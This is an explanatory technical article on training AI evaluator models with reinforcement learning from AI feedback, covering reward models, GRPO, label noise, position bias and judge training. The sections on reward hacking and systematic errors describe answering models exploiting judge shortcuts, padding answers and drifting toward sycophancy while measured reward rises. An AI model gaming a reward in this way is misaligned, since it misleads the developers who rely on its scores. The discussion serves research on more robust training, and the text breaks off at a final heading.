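# Training AI evaluators with reinforcement learning from AI feedback: failure modes and reward design

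## What it means to train an evaluator with AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model with rewards based on another model's judgments instead of a person's. Developers mostly use it to train assistants to give answers that another model rates highly, but it can also train the model that does the rating. Such an evaluator, usually called a judge, compares another model's output with an alternative or gives it a score, often after writing out some reasoning. Judges score benchmarks, label training data and supply rewards for further training, so a judge's faults affect both benchmark results and the models trained on its labels or rewards.

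### From human labels to AI labels

The method descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a tactful refusal, but most people can pick the better of two, so RLHF trains models on people's comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used a person's choices between short stretches of an agent's behaviour in place of the reward that an environment would normally supply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3 in three steps. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Finally, the team used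 reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Human raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, Lambert (2025) estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Bias is the more serious problem when training a judge, because noise tends to average out over a hundred thousand labels while bias remains, and reinforcement learning is good at finding any pattern that reliably earns reward.

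Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. Their team at Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to be harmless but not evasive, without using human labels for harm. In a supervised stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to written principles (the "constitution"), and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of many provocative prompts. A separate language model received the prompt, both answers and one of 16 principles, and chose answer (A) or (B).

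This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The team mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the mixture, and used its scores to reward the assistant. After the labelling, the process was the same as in RLHF. People still wrote the principles and labelled helpfulness.

### Labeller, judge and answering model

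Constitutional AI uses three models, each with a different job. The labeller, the model that chose (A) or (B), supplies the verdicts that training treats as correct. The judge, the preference model, learns to reproduce those verdicts. The answering model, the assistant, learns to write responses that the judge rates highly.

The usual terms don't clearly distinguish these jobs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge" for both the labeller and the models that learn from it, although its experiment separates the two unusually cleanly. The labeller is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The judges are Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the answering models include Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

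Suppose a user asks for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, and the training set contains an answer written by another model. Their pipeline would process this item as follows.

1. The labeller takes in the request and the answer, reasons at length, and returns a whole number from 0 to 9. Say it returns 6. That 6 is now the reference label.
2. The judge gets the same request and answer without the 6. It has already learned to imitate the labeller's written reasoning. Now it writes eight separate assessments, each ending in a rating, and the training program pays more for a rating the nearer it lands to 6.
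3. The item itself stops there, and what survives of it is a small change in the judge's weights. The answering model receives a fresh request, one that played no part in the judge's training, and writes eight answers. The judge rates each of them, and those ratings are the reward.

The third step does not use the labeller. Liu and colleagues used it again only to grade the answering models on about 1,000 held-out requests.

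Suppose the answer really deserved a 3. Nothing later in the chain corrects the labeller's mistake. The judge earns reward for repeating it, and the answering model earns reward for writing more answers of that kind. The final grading would also miss it, because the same labeller does the grading.

One model can also be both labeller and judge. In the strict sense, AI feedback means preference labels. A model picks the better of two answers, developers train a reward model on the picks, and the reward model provides the reward for reinforcement learning. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) calls this canonical RLAIF and compares it with a shortcut, direct RLAIF, in which an off-the-shelf model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training and the rating serves as the reward. Direct RLAIF uses the same model for both jobs, so developers don't train a judge.

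The looser sense of RLAIF covers both arrangements, along with any other reinforcement learning in which a model supplies the labels, ratings or rewards. Work on judges needs the looser sense because a judge's reference label is often a rating of a single output rather than a preference, and because the judge may itself be trained with reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI trained its preference model with ordinary supervised learning and used reinforcement learning only for the assistant. Liu and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning, so their pipeline runs it twice, with a different reward each time.

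### Comparing and rating

A pairwise judge chooses the better of two outputs. A pointwise judge gives one output a rating on a scale. The standard bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each output $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$ and that the probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

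If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the model predicts that it wins about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap raises this to about 88%. Developers train a reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ on each labelled pair, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

When a judge learns scores from comparisons, only the difference between two scores affects the fit. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1, so the learned scores have no fixed zero and no natural cut-off. This is harmless when the task is to rank answers to one prompt, but it is an obstacle when a judge has to flag every output at or above some level, because the comparisons don't determine that level. Training pointwise ratings against reference labels does determine it, but causes other problems, such as a judge that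 puts nearly all its ratings on one side of the cut-off.

Pairwise judges have an advantage in accuracy. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that comparing answers is easier and more consistent than scoring each alone, so quite small pairwise models do well. They cite a 0.4-billion-parameter model whose rankings correlated best with ChatGPT's. But pairwise judging takes more computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, and eight answers already make 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that training an answering model took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one, and they used pointwise judges for most of their experiments.

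### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains judges and answering models in the same way, using a policy gradient. The model generates a text, which receives a score. The training program computes which small changes to the weights would make that text more probable. It moves the weights in that direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount that grows with the size of the score.

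A raw rating makes a poor score for this purpose. A 6 is a bad result on an easy request where every other answer gets an 8, and a good one on a hard request where the rest get a 3. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), handles this by sampling several outputs for the same prompt and comparing each with its own group. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage,

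$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Take four answers with ratings 3, 5, 5 and 7. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The best answer becomes more probable, the worst less so, and the middle two have no effect.

Ratings of 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1 give the same four advantages, so the division can turn a trivial difference, or noise in the judge's ratings, into a full-sized update. If all four answers get the same rating, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing, so the answering model learns nothing from a judge whose ratings have bunched at one value. Liu and colleagues reduced ties by using the judge's expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns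 to each.

### Why train a judge when a large model will do

A developer could prompt a strong general model instead of training an evaluator, but cost is one reason not to. At every training step, the answering model produces several answers to each prompt, and the evaluator has to rate them all. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, hosting reasoning judges with only 4 or 8 billion parameters took four eight-GPU nodes, as many as training the answering model, for runs of about 120 hours. Using the largest available model as the judge would quickly become expensive.

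Fit to a particular standard is the stronger argument, I think it is fair to say on the numbers.

Before fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, scored 41.73 for agreement with the labeller, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Giving it a rubric written by the labeller for each request raised the score to 60.90. After fine-tuning on the labeller's ratings, it scored 87.82 without a rubric.

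Evidence on consistency is more mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared two fine-tuned judges of 3 billion parameters with a general model of the same size. On a measure of inconsistency, where lower is better, the general model scored 0.530, while the fine-tuned judges scored 0.245 and 0.515.

There is also evidence against training a dedicated evaluator. Lambert advises that developers generally don't need their own judge unless the task involves substantial private information, because the leading models already have extensive training in judging. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4, a general model of 14 billion parameters, agreed with the reference verdicts 89.55% of the time across eight benchmarks, with no judge-specific training and only ten tokens for its answer. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), all the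 specialised judges did worse on average than a general 7-billion-parameter model when given custom criteria. Lee and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from canonical RLAIF, which trains a separate reward model, 60% of the time when the AI labeller was the same small size in both. They point out that a reward model goes stale during training because the answering model's outputs drift away from the early ones the reward model learned from.

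*JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges did not consistently beat general models, and that most showed position bias, meaning that the order of the two answers affected the verdict. But the paper's own trained judge was more consistent than models five times its size. *FairJudge* (2026) also reports gains that model size alone does not explain, and attributes them to judge-specific data and staged training.

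These findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their judges on the same kind of data, with the same labeller. The specialised judges that did badly were tested on criteria that someone else wrote later. So training a judge seems worthwhile when the developer has a fixed standard and labels that reflect it, but a judge trained for another purpose seems to work less well than a well-prompted general model. The 87.82 figure measures agreement with gpt-oss-120b rather than correctness.

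### Reward hacking can happen twice

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal account. It calls a proxy reward, which training optimises, unhackable if raising its expected value never lowers the expected true reward, which captures what the designer wants. This condition almost never holds. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (all the ways of behaving, including randomised ones), a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. In all other cases, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, but experiments are needed to tell whether a given training run makes such a change.

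*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases by cause. In some, the scoring rule is flawed, and the model does exactly what it rewards. In others, the rule is reasonable, but the environment has a gap that lets the model bypass the task. The paper describes the boundary between the two as fuzzy. It is even fuzzier for judges, because a judge is both the scoring rule and software that takes in text from the model it scores.

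Training rewards the judge for matching the reference label, as a proxy for sound judgment on new cases. If longer answers usually carry the better label, the judge can earn most of its reward by favouring length. The answering model earns its reward from the judge's rating, which stands in for the true aim of a good answer. Bai and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in 2022, when assistants trained too long against the preference model grew overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

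The two can compound, because the answering model can exploit any shortcut the judge takes. A good agreement score offers little protection against this. Every answering model trained on ratings from the 14-billion-parameter judge that reached 87.82 still showed severe reward hacking by the end of the run. The judge's ratings climbed towards the maximum of 9 while the labeller's fell.

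## How a model produces the labels

The labels a judge learns from usually come from a general-purpose model that answers a fixed prompt about each item. Lee and colleagues described one such procedure in 2023, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Those models are long out of date, but the procedure has few steps, and the points where errors can enter are easy to see.

### From a prompt to a soft preference

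One of their tasks was to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The prompt contains an introduction to the task, sometimes a few worked examples, then the post with its two summaries, and finally the words "Preferred Summary=". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the researchers didn't need the labeller to write out a verdict. They read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2" and applied a softmax, which turns them into two shares that add up to one:

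$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}} = \sigma(\ell_1-\ell_2).$$

This is the same $\sigma$ as in the Bradley-Terry model, with the gap between the log-probabilities in place of the difference in scores.

Adding reasoning requires a second call to the model. The first prompt ends by asking the labeller to explain which summary is better. The second prompt contains the first prompt, the explanation and the usual ending, and the two probabilities come from the second call.

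Suppose summary A comes first and the log-probabilities are −0.9 for "1" and −1.6 for "2". The gap of 0.7 gives A a share of 0.67. Suppose that when A comes second, the log-probabilities are −0.7 for "1" and −1.1 for "2". The first summary is again the more probable choice, so A's share is only 0.40. Averaging the two runs gives a label of about 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B, so most of the apparent preference for A in the first run came from its position.

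The swap changes the score gap that the reward model is trained toward. The loss on this pair is lowest when A scores 0.14 higher than B. With the label from the first run alone, it would be lowest at a gap of 0.7. With a hard label ("A wins"), no gap minimizes the loss, because widening the gap always lowers it further.

Lee and colleagues found that the largest PaLM 2 labeller picked the same position after the swap on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. In these cases, the largest model usually favoured the first summary, and the two smaller ones the second. Averaging the results from both orders cancels this bias, but it can't recover a judgment that the labeller never made. A labeller that always picks the first position with the same confidence ends up at 0.5 on every pair, so a judge can't learn anything from its labels.

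With the best prompt, the largest labeller agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 62.7%. Human annotators agreed with one another 73–77% of the time on the full dataset, but the comparison favours the labeller, because it was tested only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. More elaborate labelling didn't reliably help. Asking for reasoning raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5% when the prompt had a short introduction, but adding eight worked examples to a prompt with a detailed introduction lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%. Agreement also fell, from 78.0% to 72.8%, when the labeller sampled 16 explanations at high randomness and averaged the results instead of using a single explanation.

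### What the labels achieved

The researchers trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on human labels, then used each to train an assistant. In conversations designed to draw out harmful replies, people rated 88% of the RLAIF assistant's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the supervised baseline from which both started. Correcting for length raised the RLAIF and RLHF figures to 91% and 78%. On summaries the two methods were about equal: people preferred RLAIF to the baseline 71% of the time, and RLHF to the baseline 73% of the time. Correcting for length lowered these figures to 59% and 61%, so longer summaries explain a good part of both.

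The reward model behind the 88% result matched held-out human preferences about harmlessness 69.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels. Accuracy on held-out labels is evidently only a rough predictor of how useful a reward will be.

The labeller in these runs was much larger than the model in training, so the gains might just reflect knowledge transferred from a stronger model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) gives some support to this reading, because it found that supervised training on a stronger model's answers consistently matched or beat RLAIF. But Lee and colleagues also tried a labeller the same size as the model in training, and people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time.

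Direct RLAIF, which uses the labeller's expected rating as the reward, gives a cleaner test of whether a model can improve without a stronger teacher. For helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting policy were exactly the same model. People preferred the trained version 66% of the time, apparently because the model could recognise better answers than it usually wrote.

### Ratings and rankings

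A judge that has to flag items above a cut-off needs ratings as labels, because comparisons don't determine where the cut-off falls. A developer who also needs preferences may have to collect them separately, because preferences derived from ratings often disagree with direct choices. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a choice that flipped with the order counted as a tie. Across 42,000 pairs, the preference implied by the ratings matched the direct choice 42% of the time. For human annotators, the two matched on 40.6% of 500 pairs.

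Most of these mismatches are a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Reversals, where the two formats produced opposite winners, made up 8.9% of the pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 14.2% of those judged by people. But among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people.

The ties come largely from coarse ratings. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so 57.4% of pairs tied on ratings, compared with 47.1% when it chose between the answers directly. A judge trained on such labels would see mostly 5s and 6s, which alone could make its own ratings bunch together. People also seem to weigh different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred a dense one to a dull one, but people rating them marked the dense answer down heavily for ignoring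 part of the instructions.

The choice of format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, then measured how often the picks beat a reference model's answers. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on rankings raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the rankings model and 5 for the ratings model. That difference is too small to mean much, but the rankings model no longer had a large advantage. A developer who wants a judge to rate should therefore collect ratings and test with them, even though comparisons are easier to make.

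### Labels known by construction

A developer can label a pair of answers without asking for an opinion on which is better by making one answer worse on purpose. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a model answers a request, then writes a closely related but different request and answers that one properly too. The second answer should be a worse response to the original request. *BabelJudge* (2026) starts from a good reference answer, applies a controlled change that lowers its quality, and labels the original as better. *J1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge on pairs made the way *Self-Taught Evaluators* makes them.

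These labels don't depend on anyone's ability to tell the two answers apart. A labeller's taste for long answers can't affect them, and they can be right even for questions that no available labeller could answer. But they are reliable only if the change lowers quality. Suppose a request asks for the causes of the French Revolution. If the altered request asks for its consequences, the second answer is plainly worse. If it asks for the main causes, the second answer may be just as good, and the label is then arbitrary. When the change is instead to cut a sentence from a padded answer, it may even improve the answer.

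A judge trained on correct labels may still learn too little. It could pick the better answer in every causes-and-consequences pair by checking the topic, without learning to notice a wrong date. The pairs cover only the faults that the developer introduced, and real answers may fail in other ways. Testing the judge on held-out pairs made by the same method is also somewhat circular, because those pairs contain the same kinds of faults.

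The construction also doesn't show how much worse the damaged answer is. If the original is an 8, the damaged answer could be a 7 or a 2. A pointwise judge with a cut-off needs that information, so constructed pairs can supplement rated examples but can't replace them.

### Random errors and systematic ones

The pattern of a labeller's mistakes matters more than their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on the true verdict, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the question or answer, such as length or a particular word.

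Random errors mostly weaken the signal. Suppose a perfect labeller would prefer A in 90% of similar pairs, but a faulty process flips 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A falls to $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$. With enough data the judge still learns the right order, but the Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. At a 50% flip rate the gap is zero.

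*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in part of a preference dataset. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for one small reward model, and swapping about 33% did so for a larger one, while accuracy reflected the damage much less. With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no preference, but the reward model's scores still tended to follow answer length, so a judge trained on useless labels can learn a definite but arbitrary standard.

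Systematic errors don't average out, because the judge can't distinguish them from the standard it should learn. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about human annotators whose mood or fatigue pushes their choices in one direction. Even a small shift in preference, from 0.50 to 0.53, gives the favoured feature a consistently higher score, and a model trained on that score can produce the feature much more often.

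Good instructions to the labeller don't necessarily prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between answers under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was visible only because this reward model, unlike an ordinary neural one, adds up scores for named behaviours.

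The usual tests also miss some systematic errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the grades barely affected accuracy on pairs. This result is reassuring for ranking, but not for a judge that applies a cut-off. A labeller that rates everything one point too high keeps every pair in the right order but still puts many items on the wrong side of the cut-off.

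*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Tencent, most clearly demonstrates how a biased labeller affects the final model. The team used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label answers to 18,500 prompts, prompting it for reasoning and averaging its labels over both orders of the answers. After training on those labels, their 13-billion-parameter model won 58.13% of human comparisons with the version before training. But the share of its answers that evaluators found satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful, fell from 62.92% to 58.33%.

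People preferred the new answers but found fewer of them satisfactory. According to Li and colleagues, the wins came mostly from answers that were already satisfactory and now had more detail and better style. The extra detail also brought in more false statements and faulty reasoning, which made other answers unsatisfactory. This happened because the labeller often couldn't work out the correct answer and tended to score the more detailed and polished one higher. Human checkers agreed with 78.05% of its labels on open questions, 55.55% on maths problems and 48.13% on multiple-choice questions, which is about chance level.

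The human evaluation had only 240 prompts, so the drop amounts to 11 answers. But the average score on four benchmarks also fell, from 47.26 to 39.42 after 360 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

Li and colleagues improved the labels for maths and multiple choice by giving the labeller the known solutions. The labeller checked each final answer and preferred correct answers to wrong ones. When both answers were correct it compared their reasoning, and when both were wrong it gave no preference. Label accuracy rose to 80.0% for maths and 82.21% for multiple choice, at almost no extra cost. The retrained model satisfied evaluators 65.00% of the time and still won 56.87% of comparisons. Much of the damage therefore came from asking the labeller to solve the problem and judge the answers at the same time.

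### When noisy labels slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much random error reinforcement learning can tolerate. Take a single prompt, with answers that are either correct or wrong and a checker that pays a reward of 1 or 0. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that earn the 1, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that earn it. Their difference is Youden's index, an old measure of the quality of diagnostic tests:

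$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

If a fraction $p$ of the model's current answers are wrong, the average reward is

$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp.$$

GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, $s = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantages are then

$$\text{correct answers: } \frac{\text{TPR}-q}{s} = \frac{Jp}{s}, \qquad \text{wrong answers: } \frac{\text{FPR}-q}{s} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{s}.$$

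Only $J$ can be negative here, so its sign decides which answers become more common. Writing $\eta$ for the learning rate, Rad and colleagues obtain

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\eta J}{s}\,[p(1-p)]^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, training eliminates wrong answers. When it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and when it is negative, wrong answers replace right ones.

If 60% of answers are wrong and the checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, then $J$, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.5. The average advantages are 0.6 for correct answers and −0.4 for wrong ones. A perfect checker would give about 1.22 and −0.82, so the noise roughly halves the speed of training. If the checker instead accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the advantages become −0.24 and 0.16, and training makes the model worse.

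Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly corrupting the unit test results. The model started at about 12.8%.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
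| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The two runs at 0.3 also suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. The title's stronger claim, that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate, is harder to confirm because the runs had a fixed length and the noisier ones ended lower. The paper's own theory also makes an exception when training penalizes drift from the original model, since the final share of wrong answers then depends on $J$.

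The condition also applies to judges. Suppose a pairwise judge earns 1 when its verdict matches the label, and the label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. A correct verdict earns the reward with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, so $J = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. Labels that are right slightly more than half the time should therefore be enough to train the judge, given random errors and long training.

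The derivation assumes a new error for every answer, but in judge training all the sampled verdicts on an item are scored against the same label. If that label is wrong, $J$ is −1 for the item, and every pass over it trains the judge towards the wrong verdict. Learning then depends on the correctly labelled items having a stronger effect on the shared weights, which the derivation leaves out because it models a single prompt. Experiments with answering models are fairly encouraging. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a Qwen model that reached 72.02% on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, against 75.85% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, though, so the tolerance depends on the model.

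Systematic errors are a bigger problem for the theory, because the model being trained can change $J$. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted answers close to the correct one. Within about 50 steps, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Correct and wrong answers then both earned the reward, so $J$ was nearly zero and progress stopped. They then halved the range of accepted errors, keeping only those on one side of the correct value. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, apparently because it pushed the model towards over- or underestimating. A labeller that errs mostly in one direction could likewise push a judge's ratings too high or too low.

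Real checkers can be less harmful than these designed ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that wrongly accept some programs but have a positive $J$ overall, and found that training did not amplify the errors on average. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks.

The labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo are similarly uneven. Human checkers agreed with 58.60% of them overall, which converts to a $J$ of about 0.17 and looks safe, but $J$ is 0.56 for open questions, 0.11 for maths and −0.04 for multiple choice. With 500 pairs checked in each category, the multiple-choice figure is indistinguishable from zero, so those labels contained no usable information about which answer was better.

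## How a judge is trained by reinforcement learning

A label is usually a verdict or a number, without the reasoning behind it. To teach a judge to reason through supervised fine-tuning, a developer therefore also needs written reasoning for it to copy, usually from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning needs only the labels, because the judge writes its own reasoning and the training program rewards it when its verdict matches the label.

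### One update

Take a pairwise judge and one labelled item: a user's question, answers A and B, and the reference label "A".

1. The training program puts the question, both answers and the rubric into a prompt. The rubric may be a detailed list of criteria or just a line asking for accuracy and helpfulness.
2. The judge writes eight separate judgments. Sampling is random, so they differ. One may start by solving the problem itself, another by checking answer A line by line. Each ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.
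3. The program compares each verdict with the reference label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has no effect on the reward.
4. Group normalisation turns the eight rewards into advantages, which drive the change to the weights.

Suppose six of the eight verdicts are "A". The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.433$, so the advantages are

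$$\text{right: } \frac{1-0.75}{0.433} = +0.577, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{0-0.75}{0.433} = -1.732.$$

Each wrong verdict gets three times the push of a right one, but there are a third as many of them, so the totals balance. In general, if a share $q$ of the verdicts is right, each right one gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, so the rarer outcome gets the bigger push. On a hard item where only one verdict in eight is right, that verdict gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

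If a judge's eight judgments of an item are all right or all wrong, they provide no training signal, just as tied ratings provide none for an answering model, but they take as much compute to generate as a mixed group. All-right groups become more common as the judge improves. A judge that is right 75% of the time on an item gets all eight right about 10% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time does so about 66% of the time.

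This offers some protection against bad labels. If the label is wrong and the judge is confidently right, all eight verdicts usually earn 0 and the label has no effect. But if one verdict agrees with the wrong label, it gets the full +2.65.

The advantage applies to every token of the judgment. Written out, the quantity that GRPO increases is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}},$$

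where $o_i$ is a judgment of $|o_i|$ tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current weights divided by the probability when the judge wrote it. The clipping removes any benefit from moving a token's probability much further than a fraction $\epsilon$, often 0.2, before the judge writes fresh judgments. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the judge has drifted from its starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting.

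The reward depends only on the verdict, so the judge earns the same reward for choosing "A" whether it checked the arithmetic or simply picked the longer answer.

### J1: judges trained on synthetic pairs

*J1*, from a team at Meta, trained judges with little more than this loop and 22,000 synthetic pairs. About 17,000 are altered-request pairs built from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The other 5,000 come from maths problems, and the worse answer in each pair reached the wrong result. The judge wrote five judgments per prompt.

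Each pair of answers appears in both orders within the same batch, so the team can add a consistency reward, which the judge gets only if it picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one of the two orders, so its basic reward is the same on average as that of a judge that guesses at random. It never gets the consistency reward, while the random guesser gets it a quarter of the time.

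Three kinds of pairwise judge performed about equally well: one wrote a verdict, one wrote a score for each answer, and one wrote both. The pointwise judge scored answers from 0 to 10. Because the synthetic pairs contain no reference ratings, the team had this judge score the two answers in a pair separately and gave it a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. The team also trained a multitask judge on both the pairwise and pointwise formats.

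The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of paired answers. The middle column shows EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same kind of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from a stored set of good and bad judgments, whereas GRPO generates new ones throughout training.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48.3 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
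| Llama, 70 billion | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion (multitask) | 77.3 | – | 80.8 |

The gain is smallest for Qwen3, which already reasoned at length before any judge training, and it varies by benchmark. On PPE Correctness, where one answer in each pair is verifiably right, the Qwen3 judge improved from 66.5 to 76.8. On JudgeBench, it improved from 70.8 to 71.4, a difference of about two of the 350 pairs. The judge's average score beat those of OpenAI's o3 (77.4) and DeepSeek-R1 (78.4), two 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken.

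Training the judge on both orders of each pair did not eliminate position bias. On PPE Correctness, the 32-billion-parameter pairwise judge was right on 74.6% of pairs in one order and 74.2% in the other, but it was right in both orders on only 65.2%, and 14.5% of its verdicts changed when the order was reversed. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so order can't change its verdict, but it can give both responses the same score. The pointwise version was right on 69.3% of pairs and tied on 13.0%. *J1* concludes that pairwise judging is better when the order is random and pointwise judging is better when consistency matters. But breaking ties at random would raise the pointwise judge's accuracy to about 75.8%, so I'd call the two formats roughly equal on this test. Averaging many sampled scores also breaks ties, and averaging 32 raised the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge's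 accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%.

The formats differ more in how the judge uses the scale. The multitask judge can score answers alone or in pairs, so the team could compare the two formats with the same weights. Scores of 8 to 10 were the most common in both, but scores given in pairs were more thinly spread over the scale, with a wider gap between the better and the worse answer. The team attributes this to the judge being able to contrast paired answers directly.

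The reward probably contributes as well, because it is the same whether the pointwise judge gives two answers 9.1 and 9.0 or 9 and 2. Training therefore doesn't push the judge to separate answers widely or to use the lower half of the scale. Like Bradley-Terry scores, its scores have no fixed level, so they can't be used with a cut-off.

Based on one of the team's smaller tests, differences of a point or two between judges don't mean much. Giving the 8-billion-parameter judge a reward of −1 instead of 0 for wrong verdicts lowered its average from 61.8 to 60.4. Both schemes reward correct verdicts with 1, so they produce exactly the same advantages after group normalisation. Unless there was a third outcome, such as an unreadable verdict, the difference is mostly noise between runs. On FollowBenchEval, the smallest benchmark, the score fell from 48.3 to 42.0, or about 13 of 205 pairs.

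### Rewards with more parts

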